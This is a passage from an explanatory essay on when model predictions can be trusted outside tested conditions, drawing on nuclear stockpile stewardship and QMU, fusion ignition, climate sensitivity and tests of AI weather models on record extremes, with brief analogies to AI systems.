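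A modeller who knows that the damping rule is faulty, but not why, cannot justify the extrapolation either. Widening the error bars until they cover the data does not help, because the unknown cause might have a much larger effect on a heavier weight. Someone who sees an AI system depart from its usual behaviour and does not know why is in a similar position.

A modeller who notices that the damper warms up can work out how the error should change with mass. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the fluid should warm less and the damping should vary less. Error bars fitted to light weights should therefore be too wide for a heavy one, which is safer than being too narrow. The data support this, since fitting them requires a spread in damping of 0.041 for a mass of 1 and 0.023 for a mass of 2. The prediction for a mass of 5 gave the true top speed a reasonable probability. The example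 shows how knowing the cause of an error can justify a prediction that a good fit could not, although one success in a simulated system is modest evidence for the procedure and two masses are few for a trend.

### Nearly decomposable systems

The argument holds only if parts keep their behaviour when combined. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, described systems with this property in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently over a short time, and over a longer time it depends on the others only through their overall state.

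His example was a building whose rooms are divided into cubicles. Suppose it has two rooms with two cubicles each, and no heat escapes from the building. A cubicle warms by 1 degree per hour for each degree its neighbour in the same room is warmer, but by only 0.01 degrees per hour for each degree the other room's average is warmer.

| Time | Room A, cubicle 1 | Room A, cubicle 2 | Room B, cubicle 1 | Room B, cubicle 2 |
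|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 °C | 16 °C | 12 °C | 8 °C |
| 3 hours | 19.7 °C | 19.7 °C | 10.3 °C | 10.3 °C |
| 3 days | 16.2 °C | 16.2 °C | 13.8 °C | 13.8 °C |

Predicting the temperature of room A over the following days requires only the average temperature of room B, not the temperature of each cubicle. If the wall between the rooms leaked heat as fast as the partitions between the cubicles, temperatures would even out between the rooms about as fast as within them, and the temperature of each cubicle would matter throughout.

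Physics has a similar separation between scales. Sornette, Davis and colleagues (2007) observe in *A General Strategy for Physics-Based Model Validation* that researchers found the laws of thermodynamics and fluid flow only by ignoring most molecular detail. A constitutive relation works because billions of molecules affect the flow only through a few totals and averages, such as density and temperature.

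When the interactions are known, engineers can combine parts that they have measured separately. Suppose that the copper plate, still moving at 2 km/s, hits a block of a common aluminium alloy instead of copper. The two metals stay in contact, so at the surface between them they must have the same velocity u and the same pressure P. Each metal's own measured line gives one equation:

aluminium: P = 2.785 × (5.33 + 1.34u) × u

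copper: P = 8.93 × (3.94 + 1.49 × (2 − u)) × (2 − u)

Both hold only if u is 1.37 km/s and P is about 27 GPa. This prediction needs shots on each metal alone and the momentum balance, which applies to both. It can be made before anyone has fired copper at aluminium.

Separability also reduces the number of experiments needed. Hills and Dowding consider a model with 25 parameters. Testing every combination of a low, a middle and a high value would take 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, experiments. (Their report gives 15,635, apparently from cubing 25 instead.) If each parameter belonged to a part that could be tested alone, 75 experiments would be enough. Without such a separation, most combinations remain untested, and a prediction that appears to lie inside the tested range may be an extrapolation.

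### Errors that cancel and parts that interact

Errors in two closures can cancel each other. Suppose a wall has one layer of brick and one of foam, with thermal resistances of 1 and 3 in suitable units. An engineer who has measured only the whole wall's resistance, 4, might assign 2 to each layer and still match the measurement. For a new wall with a second layer of foam, the engineer would predict 6, but the true resistance is 7. Repeating the original measurement would not reveal the mistake.

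Such compensating errors are a risk whenever people tune several closures against the same overall result, as climate modellers do with closures for clouds. The National Research Council warns that the fitted constants of a model with a structural fault may partly compensate for that fault and should not be taken for real properties of the material. A neural network is an extreme case, because gradient descent fits all its weights together and does not stop errors in one part from offsetting errors in another.

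Measuring the brick and the foam separately would solve the engineer's problem. Oliver and colleagues therefore recommend arranging experiments in a pyramid. The bottom level has many cheap experiments that each involve one closure, and these are best for fitting constants. Higher levels have fewer and more expensive experiments on combinations of parts, which test whether the closures still work together. The top level has tests of systems close to the real one, which offer the best chance of finding effects nobody had thought of.

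The higher levels are necessary because some effects appear only in combination. Under Darcy's law, for example, the flow of water through wet sand is proportional to the pressure gradient. In half-dry soil, air fills some of the pores, and capillary forces at the boundary between air and water pull the water along. According to Hills and Dowding, hydrologists keep the form of the law but let the conductivity vary steeply with wetness, often using a formula chosen only because it fits the data for that soil. Mass is still conserved, but the conductivity formula offers little guidance about soils that haven't been measured.

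Turbulence is even harder to model because eddies of all sizes exchange energy, with no clear gap between large and small. Engineers have useful closures for turbulent flow, but trust them mainly for flows similar to those used to fit the closures. Codes for fusion experiments have a similar problem.

### Disagreement about validation

Scientists have not agreed on how to judge extrapolations of this kind. In 2012 the National Research Council found no common mathematical framework for judging them, and in 2014 Oliver and colleagues reported no agreement on best practice. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes and her co-authors had earlier argued that nobody can validate a numerical model of a natural system, because such systems are always open to outside influences and different models can fit the same data.

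Sornette and colleagues reply that this is true of every scientific hypothesis. Tests can never prove a model, but trust in it can grow as it passes more of them, especially tests that differ from earlier ones. This is a fair description of how scientists come to rely on a theory, but it helps less when the prediction concerns conditions that no test can reach.

The council distinguishes two ways to judge a model. One compares its predictions with the real process. The other checks every component and the links between them, and infers that the whole model must be right if they are. Only the second is possible when there are no data from the real process, and it can fail if a component is missing. The council cites a 1999 groundwater study by Annie Kersting and colleagues as an example of a missing process. Plutonium dissolves poorly and sticks to rock, so hydrologists had expected it to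 stay near the sites of underground nuclear tests in Nevada. Kersting's team found some 1.3 kilometres from its source, attached to tiny particles carried by the groundwater.

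## Nuclear weapons assessed without test explosions

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in a test in 1992. Its weapons laboratories still have data from its test explosions, but the data come mostly from weapons that were new at the time. The laboratories now have to predict how such weapons would perform after decades in storage.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the US government has relied on Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship since 1993 to assess its nuclear weapons without test explosions. Computer codes calculate the explosion from conservation laws and closures, and scientists check the codes against records of more than 1,000 American tests. New experiments measure how the materials behave. In subcritical experiments, for example, chemical explosives shock plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.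 Technicians also dismantle weapons from the stockpile and look for deteriorated parts. Every year the Pentagon and the Department of Energy use this evidence to certify that the weapons would work.

### Margins and uncertainties

The laboratories organise the evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005) reviewed it in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* for JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government. They explain the idea using a petrol engine as an example.

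A spark either has enough energy to light the fuel or it doesn't. Well above the minimum, a slightly weaker spark makes almost no difference, because the fuel releases the same energy once it burns. Near the minimum, a slight weakening can stop the engine. Eardley and colleagues call a step of this kind a gate and the sudden drop in output a cliff. The usual way to estimate an error in an output R is to multiply the error in an input x by the slope:

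δR = (∂R/∂x) × δx

Far from the cliff the slope is close to zero, so this formula gives almost no error and no warning of the drop. QMU instead compares the distance to the cliff with the uncertainty about that distance:

M = V − T

U = U₁ + U₂

Here V is the best estimate of the lowest value the system delivers in normal operation, and T is the best estimate of the threshold it must exceed. U₁ is how far the true delivered value might be below V, and U₂ is how far the true threshold might be above T. If M/U is greater than 1, the system passes the gate even if V is too high by U₁ and T is too low by U₂.

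Suppose an engine's weakest spark delivers 30 millijoules, give or take 2, and the fuel needs 20, give or take 3, to ignite. The margin is 10 and the uncertainty is 5, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2. Ten years later the ignition coil has worn, and its weakest spark delivers only 26, give or take 3. The margin and the uncertainty are now both 6, so the ratio is 1. The engine may still start every morning, so ordinary use would not reveal the change.

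At a ratio of 2, the chance that the spark is too weak depends on what U means, and the table gives that chance for four possible meanings.

| Meaning of U | Chance of failure when M/U = 2 |
|---|---|
| An absolute limit on the error | None |
| Two standard deviations of a bell curve | About 1 in 30,000 |
| One standard deviation of a bell curve | About 1 in 44 |
| The half-width of a Lorentzian curve, which has long tails | About 1 in 7 |

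Eardley and colleagues compare long tails to the everyday chance that something is broken. Aircraft makers can measure how often that happens. The laboratories have too few data to do the same for the nuclear parts of a weapon, so they estimate the distribution from simulations and expert judgement.

### What the reviewers found

Eardley and colleagues found QMU highly promising but unfinished, with its meaning still unclear. They urged the laboratories to set up a formal process for finding every cliff. In 2009 a National Research Council committee judged the method sound and valuable, particularly for tracking how M/U changes as a weapon ages. But it found the list of gates still incomplete, and a margin cannot be calculated for a gate that has not been identified.

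The committee's criticisms of the codes are more serious. According to *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of the National Research Council's report, the codes contain four adjustable numbers, or "knobs", that stand in for processes scientists do not understand in detail. The laboratories set these knobs to match past tests, and the committee regarded them as the largest gap in the understanding of nuclear explosions. The laboratories also did not measure numerical errors separately from errors in the physics, so they could attribute a mismatch with a test to the wrong cause.

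To estimate uncertainty, the laboratories mostly varied a code's inputs and recorded how much its output changed. This shows how sensitive the code is, but only comparison with experiment can show what the code leaves out. The National Research Council saw no clear way to tell whether the error in a new case would resemble the errors in old ones, so experts have to judge how similar the cases are. They also choose the values of the code's adjustable parameters and the ranges of its inputs, and each year fewer of them have ever worked on a nuclear test.

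The committee uses an invented example to show why the source of an uncertainty matters. In it, analysis gives a weapon a 90 percent chance of working. If the doubt comes from loose manufacturing, one weapon in ten is a dud, and using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent. If the doubt is that scientists may have misjudged a material, there is a 10 percent chance that every weapon fails, and using two leaves the chance of success at 90 percent. Copies of one AI model are closer to the second case, because they share the same weights.

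### Ageing plutonium

Stewardship also requires predicting how plutonium will behave at ages no sample has reached. When a plutonium atom decays, it ejects a helium nucleus, and the recoil knocks thousands of nearby atoms out of place. Most settle back, but some damage remains and the helium accumulates. JASON (2026) defines the lifetime of a pit, the plutonium core of a weapon, as the point at which ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin. The existing pits are about 43 years old on average, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*. (NNSA is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the weapons.) No laboratory has a century-old sample, because chemists first made plutonium in the winter of 1940–41.

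Researchers therefore made some plutonium age faster by adding plutonium-238. Half of any amount of this isotope decays in 88 years, compared with 24,100 years for plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, so it decays about 275 times as fast. If one atom in twenty is plutonium-238, the mixture decays at

0.95 + 0.05 × 275 = 14.7

times the rate of pure plutonium-239, and ten years in the laboratory produce nearly 150 years' worth of decays. The laboratories have run accelerated tests since 2002 and have also examined pits from retired warheads, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reports.

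This method assumes that the damage depends on the number of decays and not on how quickly they occur. But displaced atoms and helium also move slowly through the metal, and in the faster-ageing samples they have much less time to move between decays. Keeping the samples warmer speeds up this movement, though perhaps not by the same factor for every process. Researchers can check the assumption against old pits, but only up to the age of those pits.

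In its first full study, finished in 2006, JASON concluded that most types of pit had minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. Scientific American's *An Unanswered Question at the Heart of the U.S.’s Nuclear Arsenal* reports that the others would reach that age after straightforward adjustments. In 2012 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, found no unexpected ageing for at least 150 years, according to Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*.

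JASON's advice later became more cautious. A 2019 letter reported no impending problems but urged the government to resume making pits as quickly as possible. The summary of a new full study, which the government released in August 2026, describes the plutonium as "aging slowly". The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* reports that NNSA had observed some effects of ageing since 2010. According to the SRS Watch page *Plutonium aging in U.S. nuclear arsenal not affecting weapons’ performance, study finds* (2026), JASON found that these effects do not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance.

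Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which campaigns against new pit factories, takes this to mean that little has changed since 2006. NNSA treats new pits as insurance against the remaining uncertainty, and the 2026 study also recommends having the capacity to make them. Both positions are consistent with the evidence, because confidence in a weapon can fall if U grows, even if M stays the same. However, new pits bring their own uncertainty, because a pit from a new production line may differ slightly from those in the old tests. Eardley and colleagues warn that changes made to increase a margin can add uncertainty.

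### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test of March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons (6 million tons of TNT), but it released about 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands, which American forces took days to evacuate. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard, one of whom died that September.

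The error came from a process the designers had left out, not from a failure of the laws of physics or a badly fitted constant. They had treated lithium-7, which made up part of the fuel, as practically inert, but the fast neutrons in the explosion made it react, which increased the energy released. Varying the reaction rates in the calculation would not have exposed the mistake, because the calculation did not include the missing reaction. For the same reason, the laboratories cannot find a missing process by varying the inputs to their codes.

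### The ignition campaign

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which opened in 2009, fires 192 laser beams to compress a small capsule of hydrogen fuel. Ignition means that the fuel releases more fusion energy than the lasers deliver. The facility's simulation codes predicted ignition by 2012. When the first campaign ended that September, the best shots had released a few thousand joules, well under 1 percent of the laser energy. The facility achieved ignition in December 2022, when 2.05 million joules of laser light produced 3.15 million joules of fusion energy.

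Here too the conservation laws held. The main errors were in the closures, including those for how laser light interacts with hot gas and how strongly the resulting X-rays drive the capsule. The capsule compressed less evenly than the codes predicted, and small disturbances grew and mixed shell material into the fuel. The designers had underestimated one source of disturbance, the extremely thin plastic film that held the capsule in place.

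Near the ignition threshold, tiny differences between capsules greatly changed how much energy a shot released. A shot in August 2021 came close to ignition, releasing about 1.35 million joules, but the best of several attempts to repeat it released only about half as much. For the later shot that achieved ignition, the team gained some margin by using a thicker capsule and slightly more laser energy. Just before that shot, Livermore researchers who had corrected their simulations with data from earlier shots put the chance of ignition above 70 percent. The codes became useful for prediction after a decade of failures that harmed nobody, and they had to predict a shot only slightly different from earlier ones.

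### Staying close to tested designs

The weapons codes contain much of the same physics as the ignition codes, so the ignition campaign is a reason to doubt them. But the laboratories calibrated the weapons codes on full explosions of the weapons they now assess, or of closely related designs. These codes mainly have to predict the effects of ageing and of modest changes to a design that has already worked, whereas the ignition codes had to predict a result that no laboratory had produced.

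The National Research Council accepted that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a test, but only if its design was sufficiently "close" to tested ones. It asked them to find ways to measure closeness, since a small design change could move a weapon towards a sharp drop in performance. In its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), NNSA includes a new warhead, the W93, and still plans to sustain the stockpile without explosive tests. Officials have said that the W93's main nuclear components will be based on previously tested designs. AI developers who want to make a similar argument have no archive of results from the critical regime and no agreed measure of how close a new model is to an old one.

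The United States may resume nuclear test explosions. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?* reports that his energy secretary soon said these would not be nuclear explosions. In March 2026 a senior State Department official said the government had not decided and would not rule out full underground explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. An underground blast in Nevada that September used chemical explosives, and NNSA (2026) said it was meant to improve detection of other countries' tests. By October 2026 the government had still not said clearly whether nuclear explosions would resume, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

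Some experts want tests to make sure that ageing weapons still work. The State Department official gave a different reason, saying that Russia and China were testing in secret, which both countries deny. In August 2024 the head of NNSA had said that the United States had "no technical reasons" to test, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research Service report.

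## Climate projections

The weapons laboratories can stay close to designs they once exploded. Climate scientists cannot do the same, because nobody has measured a planet with twice the pre-industrial amount of carbon dioxide in its air. Their projections start with a short calculation from well-tested laws. Most of the uncertainty enters afterwards, through closures, which are approximations of processes too small for a global model to compute.

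### From sunlight to degrees

Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun at the Earth's distance. The Earth intercepts this light over a disc, but the area of its surface is four times that of the disc, and it reflects about 30 percent of the light back to space. On average, each square metre therefore absorbs

1,361 × 0.7 ÷ 4 = 238 watts

For its temperature to stay steady, energy conservation requires the Earth to lose as much energy as it absorbs, which is 238 watts per square metre. It can lose heat only by radiation, and a body at temperature T (in kelvins, which are degrees above absolute zero) radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting σT⁴ equal to 238 gives T = 255 K, or −18 °C.

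The Earth's surface averages about 15 °C. It is warmer than −18 °C because water vapour, carbon dioxide and other gases absorb most of the heat the ground gives off, and the heat that escapes to space comes mainly from colder air higher up. Air cools by about 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so it reaches −18 °C at roughly 5 kilometres.

More carbon dioxide raises the height from which heat escapes to space. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the Earth absorbs more energy than it loses until it has warmed. Climate scientists call the initial imbalance a forcing. A standard formula puts it at 5.35 × ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre, where C/C₀ is the ratio of the new concentration to the old, which gives 3.7 for a doubling. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a 2021 chapter from the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reviews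 such estimates and gives a figure of 3.93, which includes quick adjustments in the atmosphere. Both figures rest on laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs each wavelength. Physicists can make these measurements at whatever concentration they choose, even though a doubling is new for the planet.

The last step is to find how much warming would restore the balance. The slope of σT⁴ is 4σT³, so at 255 K each degree of warming sends another 3.8 watts per square metre to space. The real atmosphere radiates from different heights at different wavelengths, and detailed calculations give 3.2 instead. Dividing 3.93 by 3.2 gives about 1.2 °C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide if nothing else changes.

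### Feedbacks and clouds

Other things do change. A feedback is a change caused by warming that adds to the warming or reduces it. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming from doubled carbon dioxide after the climate has fully adjusted, and to a first approximation it equals

3.93 ÷ (3.22 − f)

where f is the sum of the feedbacks, in watts per square metre for each degree. The IPCC adds up feedbacks from water vapour, from the way temperature falls with height, from snow and ice, from clouds and from several smaller processes. The table applies the formula to its 2021 estimates, without the smaller processes.

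| Feedbacks included | Sum of feedbacks, f | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2 °C |
| Water vapour and temperature profile | 1.30 | 2.0 °C |
| The same, with snow and ice | 1.65 | 2.5 °C |
| The same, with clouds at the best estimate (0.42) | 2.07 | 3.4 °C |
| The same, with clouds at the low end (−0.10) | 1.55 | 2.4 °C |
| The same, with clouds at the high end (0.94) | 2.59 | 6.2 °C |

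Water vapour is the largest feedback and one of the better understood. A law of thermodynamics determines how much vapour air can hold, and that amount rises by about 7 percent for each degree of warming. A less exact rule is that relative humidity stays roughly constant as the air warms, so the vapour actually in the air increases at about the same rate.

Clouds are harder. Low clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, and high thin clouds warm it by trapping heat. Many clouds are only a few hundred metres across, but a typical global model divides the air into boxes about 100 kilometres wide, so it needs a closure to say how much of each box is cloudy. One well-known formula uses only the relative humidity H and a threshold H₀ below which no cloud forms:

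cloudy fraction = 1 − √((1 − H) ÷ (1 − H₀))

At a humidity of 90 percent, a threshold of 80 percent gives 29 percent cloud cover and a threshold of 70 percent gives 42 percent. No physical law determines the threshold, so modellers adjust it and similar constants until the simulated planet reflects about as much sunlight as the real one. This allows the compensating errors described earlier.

The IPCC gives a best estimate of 3 °C for climate sensitivity, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C. This is narrower than the range due to clouds in the table because the estimate also draws on the warming observed since the nineteenth century and on evidence about past climates. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under Jule Charney estimated 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC gave the same range in 1990, raised the lower end to 2 °C in 2007 and put it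 back to 1.5 °C in 2013. Better computers did little to narrow the range over four decades. It narrowed when researchers combined several kinds of evidence. Some still reject the narrower range, including James Hansen, formerly of NASA, whose group argued in 2025 for a sensitivity of about 4.5 °C.

### Projections checked by later events

Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald published the first widely accepted calculation of this kind in 1967. They computed the radiation at each height in a single column of air. They assumed that relative humidity stays constant and that rising air stops the temperature from falling by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the model warmed the surface by about 2.4 °C, or by 1.3 °C when they held the absolute amount of water vapour constant instead of the relative humidity.

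Their model also predicted that the stratosphere, the layer that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up, would cool, because carbon dioxide there radiates heat to space more effectively than it captures heat from below. Satellites and balloons have since recorded this cooling. Ozone loss explains part of it in the lower stratosphere, but carbon dioxide is the main cause higher up. The prediction was a demanding test of the model because a brighter Sun would have warmed both the stratosphere and the air below it.

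The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided another test. It put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it formed a haze that reflected sunlight. In January 1992 Hansen's group published a forecast that the world would cool by about half a degree by late that year and then recover. Measured temperatures followed the forecast closely. Brian Soden and colleagues later showed that a model reproduced the full cooling only when it included water vapour feedback. The episode lasted a few years, so it was a weak test of slower feedbacks.

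In *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature from models published between 1970 and 2007. They compared each projection only with observations from the years after its publication, which the modellers could not have used for tuning. Ten of the 17 were consistent with the observed warming.

A projection can also be wrong because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed, even if its physics is correct. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, relying on the roughly linear relation between the two. Suppose a model projected that over a decade the world would warm by 0.3 °C and forcing would grow by 0.6 watts per square metre, but the world warmed by 0.2 °C and forcing grew by 0.4. The projected warming was 50% too high, but the model's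 response, 0.5 °C per watt per square metre, was correct. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. Hansen's main scenario from 1988 was among the projections that had too much warming, mostly because it assumed too much forcing.

*How well have climate models projected global warming?* (Hausfather, 2017), an earlier review, begins with a 1973 projection by John Sawyer of the UK Met Office. Sawyer expected about 0.6 °C of warming by the end of the century, and the world warmed by slightly less. The early projections are impressive because the world had not warmed since about 1940, so anyone extending a straight line through the previous thirty years of temperatures would have predicted little change.

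RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that this success should raise confidence that current models are "getting things right for mostly the right reasons." It does raise confidence in their projections of the global average over a few decades, but it can't determine the climate sensitivity. The oceans delay much of the warming and cooling from air pollution hides some of the rest, so models with quite different sensitivities can match the temperatures observed over the same decades.

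### Hot models and two record years

Some models in the newest large collection of climate models, which informed the IPCC's 2021 report, project too much warming. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, several climate scientists found that 10 of the 55 models had a climate sensitivity above 5 °C. Other researchers traced most of the increase in sensitivity since the previous generation of models to clouds, especially low clouds over the Southern Ocean. The IPCC responded by giving more weight to models that better matched observed warming, whereas it had previously tended to weight all models equally.

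One of the hot models, the American CESM2, simulates the present climate well. But when researchers used it to simulate the last ice age, it made the world more than 11 °C colder than before industrialisation, roughly twice the cooling that geological evidence suggests. They found a fault in how the model treated ice particles in clouds, and correcting it lowered both the ice-age cooling and the climate sensitivity. Testing the model on a climate far outside the range used for tuning had revealed a fault that comparison with today's climate had not. Past climates let climate scientists test their models under some conditions far from today's, which weapons designers and AI developers cannot do, although the evidence about those climates is indirect.

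Global temperatures set records in both 2023 and 2024, at about 1.45 and 1.55 °C above the 1850–1900 average, according to the World Meteorological Organization. Gavin Schmidt of NASA wrote in early 2024 that 2023 had been about 0.2 °C warmer than forecasts based on the previous year's conditions, and that no combination of known causes fully explained the difference.

Researchers have since proposed several contributing causes. The Pacific changed from three years of La Niña, which cools the world, to El Niño, which warms it, and some models occasionally produce a jump of this size after such a sequence. A 2020 rule cut the sulphur in ship fuel, and China had cleaned up its air, so fewer particles were reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Helge Goessling and colleagues found that the Earth reflected unusually little sunlight in 2023, largely because there were fewer low clouds, and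 calculated that this could account for the unexplained 0.2 °C.

Scientists still dispute why there were fewer low clouds. If chance or cleaner air was responsible, the long-term projections need little revision. If warming itself removed the clouds, the cloud feedback may be near the high end of the table. Two years is too short a period to distinguish between these explanations, and both years were within the range that models give for the long-term trend once natural variation is included.

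### Does a fit to the past justify confidence?

Philosophers and climate scientists disagree about how much such evidence can support. The climate scientist David Stainforth and his colleagues ran one model more than 2,000 times on volunteers' home computers, with different constants in its closures. In 2005 they reported that the versions that simulated the present climate reasonably well had climate sensitivities from below 2 °C to above 11 °C. In 2007 Stainforth and others argued that nobody can calibrate a model for a climate state nobody has observed, and that the spread among existing models is only a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

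Reto Knutti, another climate scientist, asked in a 2008 paper whether we should believe model predictions of future climate. He agreed that a model's match to the data used to build it proves little. He based his cautious confidence on the models' physical principles, on tests that modellers had not tuned for, and on the agreement between simple and complex models on the main results.

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that scientists should try to confirm only that a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as estimating global warming to within half a degree. They should not try to confirm the model as a whole, because every climate model is known to be false in some respects. On her view, a good fit to past temperatures is evidence that a model is adequate only if an inadequate model would have been unlikely to fit them.

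The philosopher Roman Frigg and his co-authors criticised official British projections that gave probabilities for local weather in the 2080s on a grid of 25-kilometre squares. They used simple equations to show that a tiny error in a nonlinear model can make its probabilities badly misleading, even if the starting conditions are perfectly known. Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that the effect of such an error depends on what is being predicted, and that the simple examples prove little about long-term averages.

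Much of the disagreement disappears once the predicted quantity is specified. The energy balance constrains the global average temperature in any climate, which is why a model from 1967 could come close to predicting it. No comparable law fixes summer rainfall in a single British valley, and Frigg and colleagues have the better case there. Stainforth's warning still deserves serious consideration for the upper end of climate sensitivity, which depends on clouds.

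### Learned models and unprecedented weather

Models based on physical laws and models based on learned statistics can be compared directly in weather forecasting, because both forecast the same storms. Physics-based weather models predict particular days and climate models predict averages, but both solve similar equations for the air. Most neural weather models contain no such equations. Gradient descent fits them to ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state some hours later, and repeating this step extends the forecast to several days. The best of these networks now score better on average than physics-based models.

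Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether such a network can predict storms stronger than any in its training data. They retrained the model FourCastNet on weather data from 1979–2015, leaving out every moment when a strong tropical cyclone (Category 3 to 5) was present, which removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained another version with a quarter of the data removed at random but the strong cyclones kept. They trained each version five times from different random weights and tested it on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the highest category.

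The versions trained on strong cyclones predicted the intensification fairly well. The version trained without them predicted central pressures that barely fell below 980 hectopascals, although the real storms fell below 970 (a lower pressure means a stronger storm). When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It scored as well as the other versions on ordinary weather, so the usual measures of accuracy did not reveal the problem.

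The reduced training set still contained winter storms outside the tropics with equally low pressures, but these did not help the network forecast strong tropical cyclones. The two kinds of storm belong to different regimes, because tropical cyclones draw their energy from condensing water vapour and winter storms from the contrast between warm and cold air. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic, the network could forecast some of the strongest storms there, apparently by using what it had learned in the other ocean.

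The finding comes from one fairly old network, but other tests support it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for the month. They compared three leading networks with HRES, the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Two of the three networks did better than HRES on average temperatures at most forecast lengths, but HRES was more accurate for records at almost every length. The networks' errors grew nearly in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in training.

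Part of this result comes from how forecasts are scored. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to forecast the average outcome. Suppose that 38 °C and 42 °C are equally likely tomorrow and the record is 41 °C. The best forecast by that measure is 40 °C, so the network does not forecast a record even if it has the odds exactly right. A second comparison that Zhang co-wrote, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), counted both missed records and false alarms for 2022. HRES missed 47 percent of heat records, and the three networks missed between 70 and 82 percent. But 65 percent of the heat records that HRES forecast did not happen, compared with 29 to 50 percent for the networks. Which model scores better therefore depends on how heavily the score penalises false alarms.

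Newer networks produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these networks with ECMWF's set of 50 physics-based forecasts for 2022. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every physics-based forecast, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the networks. A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 percent, but the networks kept an advantage on other scores. Their lead was smaller at weather stations. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

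The results fit together if a local record is usually not a record for the network. The 40 °C that London reached in July 2022 was new for London, but Seville regularly gets that hot in summer. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined an extreme case, the flood in Dubai in April 2024. In 12 hours the area received 60 millimetres of rain, nearly twice the 33 millimetres that was its highest value in the training data. GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. (ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm well.)

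The training data contained many similar storms in other places with as much rain or more. The researchers trained GraphCast further on altered data in which no such storm outside Dubai produced more than 30 millimetres in 12 hours. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressures correctly. The researchers call learning from other regions translocation, and they found no evidence of extrapolation from weaker storms. The experiment is strong evidence for translocation but weaker evidence against extrapolation, because the network learned from the altered data that rainfall in such storms has a limit. The 2025 experiment removed strong storms altogether, so it did not teach the network a limit.

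Networks have also improved at forecasting tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) reports forecasts that were better than ECMWF's in several respects across 178 cyclones, and *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system that predicts cyclone intensity better than a specialised physics-based model. These systems learned from data that included strong cyclones, so their success does not contradict the experiment with FourCastNet.

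### Learned models in a warmer climate

Translocation has a limit in a warming world, because some future conditions exist nowhere today. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, compared neural models that simulate the atmosphere over 1979–2024 from given sea temperatures. The models reproduced the past climate as well as a conventional physics-based model did, though some underestimated the warming trend. Their predictions diverged in tests outside the training range, which made the sea 2 or 4 °C warmer everywhere, according to *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026). The models do not take carbon dioxide as an input, because of concerns about overfitting. Carbon dioxide rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network could easily use it to infer the date. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*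 (2026) treats a good simulation of the past as necessary but not sufficient, much as Knutti and Parker do for physical models.

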